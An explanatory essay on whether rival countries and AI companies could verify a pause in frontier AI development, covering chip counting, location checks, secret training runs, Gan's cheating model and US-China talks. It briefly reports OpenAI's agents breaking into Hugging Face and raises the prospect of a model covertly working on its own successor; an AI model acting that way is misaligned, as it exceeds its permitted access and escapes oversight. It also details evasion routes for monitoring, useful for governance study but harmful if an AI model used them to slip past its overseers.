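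In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company announced its November delay while first on the Intelligence Index, so the delay doesn't show what it would do if it were behind.

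The new condition makes sense for a company that expects a less careful rival to take its place. But it allows a company to continue when competition is fiercest. If every developer adopted the same condition and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause, however poor their safeguards were.

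## Could rivals check that each other had stopped?

A developer or country that will pause only if its rivals can't overtake it needs to know what they are doing. If the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful models, each would worry that the other was still training one in a known data centre, had built a secret data centre, or was letting its researchers look for better algorithms. Most plans for checking compliance focus on chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them.

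Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on these bottlenecks, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China now has its own supply chain, which produces some notable AI chips.

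Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. A government could divide one training run among many small sites, none of which would look suspicious on its own.

### How many chips would a secret training run need?

The size of a training run is

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

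Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, and an efficient training run achieves about half of that. At that rate, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a day. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

A government that wanted to cheat would use more chips, and about 390 could complete 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A data centre large enough for a month-long banned run might therefore escape notice. Under Aguirre's much higher cap of 10²⁷ operations, a month-long violation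 would take about 390,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. A lower limit prevents more of the dangerous training but is harder to enforce.

Better algorithms make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would become much easier to train in secret:

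| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 390 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 130 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 43 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 14 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 2 |

After five years, the run would be small enough to be legal without any monitoring, unless the treaty's members had lowered the limits. A single invention can also suddenly reduce the computing a run needs. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing as two average years of progress. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well as training.

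### Finding and counting the chips

Under the treaty, each country would have 120 days to declare every group of more than 16 chips and bring it into a monitored facility. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody moved them. They would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had confirmed its destruction, because a government could otherwise report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

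Counting chips can show that some are missing from a declared site or a monitored factory, but it can't reveal chips that a country never declared, including those it bought before the tracking began. To find these, governments could study sales records and electricity use, question the technicians who build data centres, and demand to inspect suspicious sites. Satellites and other intelligence methods don't need the rival's permission, but they work best against large sites. A government may also hesitate to act on what its spies have found if doing so would expose the spies.

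According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start counting chips immediately, without new technology, if governments let them in. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to such inspections. American export controls already restrict sales of AI chips to dozens of countries, but they fall far short of a worldwide register.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location without entering the building. Servers in known places would send the chip a message and time the reply. If a reply arrived within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within about 300 kilometres of that server, because no signal travels faster than light. The owner would reveal only the chip's general location. But the chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and somebody who extracted the key could move the chip and leave another device behind to reply in its place.

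Today's chips aren't secure enough to prevent this. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the problem and thought a solution that could withstand a competent government would take two to five more years. If governments were already tracking the chips, adding the new devices to them might then take another one or two years.

### Are the chips doing what their owner says?

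A declared data centre could serve customers with permitted models while also training a banned one. Inspectors could look for signs of this in its electricity use, heat and network traffic without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such measurements would be enough to catch a government trying to disguise its work. The measurements would be more useful if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what readings each kind of work produces.

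A more promising method is to slow down the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of updates might be 200 gigabytes, which would take almost half an hour to send at one gigabit per second. A chatbot's answer is only a few kilobytes, so slow connections would barely affect customers, but they would make it impractical to train a large model across many groups.

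Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. This would need only small changes to existing technology. Groups of that size would prevent frontier training runs, but they wouldn't enforce the treaty's much lower limit, because 128 H100s could complete 10²⁴ operations on their own in about three months. Researchers are also finding ways to train models with less communication between chips.

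Inspectors could instead ask the owner to record everything the chips do and then check the records. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, and a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 281,000 of them, or 1.3%. The owner would therefore have to account for almost 99% of the chips' time to rule out a banned run.

The inspectors could check the records by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. If 1.3% of the jobs were false and all jobs were the same size, rerunning 230 of them at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false job. But the inspectors would need computers that both countries trusted not to leak their secrets, and no such shared facility exists.

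Engineers could also attach a secure processor to each chip. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips it communicated with. A sealed case would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for testing within two years. Until such devices are reliable, the treaty would require inspectors to stay at the data centres and owners to switch off any chips that nobody could adequately monitor.

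### Finding banned research

Chip monitoring won't detect researchers devising better ways to train models. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, so inspectors could plausibly interview many of them. The treaty would also protect and reward whistleblowers. A government would find it hard to run a large secret project without any of its researchers noticing, but it could threaten them or tell each one too little to understand the project.

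Anyone with permission to train a medium-sized model would also have to show inspectors the code, and could use only methods on an approved list. If the code contained an unfamiliar method that worked unusually well, somebody had probably been doing banned research. A careful cheater would keep new methods out of the declared runs, so this check would mainly catch leaks and mistakes.

AI models can now do some AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of August 2025, existing models didn't clearly seem capable of advancing the creation of superintelligence much, which let them concentrate on stopping new training runs and worry less about how people used existing models. METR estimates that AI assistance now nearly doubles the pace of Anthropic's progress, so inspectors would also have to check whether a model that appeared to be serving customers was working on its own successor.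 Scher and colleagues expected this to be much harder than detecting a new training run, and perhaps impossible if models became capable enough.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Even good inspectors need time to find a violation, and their governments need time to respond. In Gan's model, the time available for both shrinks the longer a pause lasts. Both countries stop improving their AI models, but their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the trailing country started cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch the leader. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more chips, even though the gap between the countries' AI models would be the same.

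Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If it is caught in time, the other country starts racing too, and the cheater gets 1. With a chance *q* of being caught in time, a cheater can expect

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2

This is less than 2.5 if *q* is above about 32%. To keep the chance at 32% as the time to respond gets shorter, the countries have to pay for more monitoring. Eventually they would be better off racing, which pays 1:

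| Months into the pause | Months available to respond | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Cooperation holds until month 18.9. If both countries also commit to doing the same safety research, with checks that they do it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until month 31.8. The calculation stops at that month because Gan's pause ends after 36 months, and a country that began cheating any later couldn't catch up before the end. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

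Delays in responding also shorten cooperation, which lasts only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation. Agreements are even harder to sustain between nearly equal rivals. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months to catch up, which is too short for an agreement to work at Gan's standard monitoring cost.

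The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is far longer than any of these periods. Under the plan, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. These measures might make detection cheaper, but Gan's results suggest that they would also have to become faster during the pause. In Gan's model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing, so another solution would be to limit the number of chips. The MIRI treaty would allow its council to cap chip production for this reason.

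The exact months depend on several assumptions:

- Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself, without data to support them.
- Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and everyone believes what they find.
- The follower wins something decisive by overtaking the leader during the pause. In Gan's own simulation, the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting on schedule.
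- The leader would always need 12 months of cheating to gain a decisive advantage. If growing compute shortened this period too, cooperation would last only until month 12.4.
- The countries never renegotiate the agreement.

Gan also assumes that a country gains by cheating if nobody catches it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, monitoring would only have to reassure each side that the other was still cooperating.

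A high risk of catastrophe creates a different problem in his model. If racing is dangerous enough, a country that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than race too, and the cheater knows this. With the 80% risk that Gan's simulation gives for a race, the threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation works from month 6.1 to 10.4.

A 32% chance of detection also means that a cheater would succeed about two times out of three. Those odds may deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but they would hardly reassure its rival. Reducing the cheater's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what either country in his example would be willing to pay for.

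### Can inspections reveal too much?

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. He notes that this leaves out an objection from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to reassure a rival may also reveal enough to threaten the inspected country. A government might then refuse an agreement it would otherwise keep, because it couldn't safely prove that it was complying.

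The objection applies strongly to AI. An inspector who reads training code to look for banned methods also learns how the permitted ones work. A rival could use a register of data centres to choose what to bomb or sabotage. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because governments could more easily disable the chips of a country that broke the treaty, but a country worried about a surprise attack would see it as a danger. Military and intelligence agencies also have large computers that they wouldn't want foreigners to examine.

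Several methods can limit what inspectors learn. Under the treaty, inspectors could see training data only under supervision and couldn't take storage devices out of the building. The most sensitive sites could use automated checks and admit fewer foreign visitors, though other countries might consider this unfair. A secure processor could report whether a computing job was permitted and nothing else. To test a model's abilities, both sides could approve code and run it on certain Nvidia chips, which can already hide each side's data from the other. But Scher and Thiergart warn that this protection may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. They also suggest that an AI could one day examine the secrets and report only its conclusion. This would be very useful, but only if both countries trusted the AI.

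These methods keep code and data secret much better than they conceal the data centres themselves. A chip that reports only its general location reveals less than a visit would, but a very large data centre is visible from the air, so its owner has little secrecy to lose. The secrecy objection is probably strongest for small and military sites, which are also the hardest to find without cooperation.

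### What nuclear inspectors already do

Nuclear agreements show that rivals can accept close monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has moved nuclear material. Inspectors could use much the same methods to count AI chips.

Some nuclear agreements also limited what inspectors could see. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could watch the gates of certain former missile factories for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh large vehicles as they left, and sometimes x-ray them, but couldn't enter the factories. This worked because a missile is large and has only one purpose. Inspectors at the gates of a data centre could spot a truck full of chips, but couldn't tell what the chips inside the building were computing.

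Arms agreements have also left out activities that governments couldn't check. The 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests, which were difficult to detect. An AI agreement could similarly begin with the largest data centres and add smaller ones as inspectors got better at finding them, although that would give a cheater more time to hide chips.

Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

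### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of serious incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council announced the same arrangements but called them an "AI Dialogue", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Trump likes to call all AI "super intelligence", so the two announcements may differ only in wording. But a treaty limiting superintelligence would need a definition both governments accepted.

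On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control. He wanted their dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported more generally that Xi had called for cooperation against security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both versions. The leaders didn't settle their disputes over AI chips and export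 controls and expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

None of these announcements limits training or gives either country a right to count chips or inspect a data centre. The incident channel could still help if a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the break-in wasn't a deliberate attack. But the channel relies on each government to report its own incidents truthfully, so it can't catch a government that is cheating.

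Chip controls could both help and hinder verification. If fewer countries have large numbers of AI chips, fewer governments have to accept inspections, as Scher and Thiergart note. But just before the summit, China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the American rules of 16 November on remote access to chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Any serious agreement would require China to share a great deal of information about its chips, and it may be reluctant to do so while the United States is using chip controls to hold it back.

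### What evaluators inside a company can establish

Companies could begin checking one another's promises before governments agree on anything. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to let in could establish some facts fairly well. For example, they could examine computer logs to find out whether Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help build its successor, check whether a postponed training run had secretly begun, and ask employees whether managers had pressed them to ignore a rule.

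Evaluators could check that the model a company submits for testing is the one it uses, and not a weaker or better-behaved version. To do this, they could compare the two models' code and weights, or a digital fingerprint of them. A match would show that they had tested the right model, but not that their tests could detect every danger. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is still in its early stages, so even an honest company with excellent evaluators might not know whether its model was safe.

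The evaluators' findings also depend on what the company lets them see. Mowshowitz says AI companies have given evaluators less access than they promised. An evaluator who can read the logs of one data centre may not know that the company has rented another. Access to financial records would help, because a large training run costs enough to show up in the accounts. A law could also give evaluators a right to stay, so that a company couldn't send them away when they found something embarrassing.

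If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had evaluators with good access, each could be more confident that the others were keeping to a common limit. Those evaluators would know nothing about a secret government laboratory, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust people chosen by American companies. It might trust them more if Chinese companies accepted evaluators under the same rules and each country could choose some of the evaluators in the other's laboratories.
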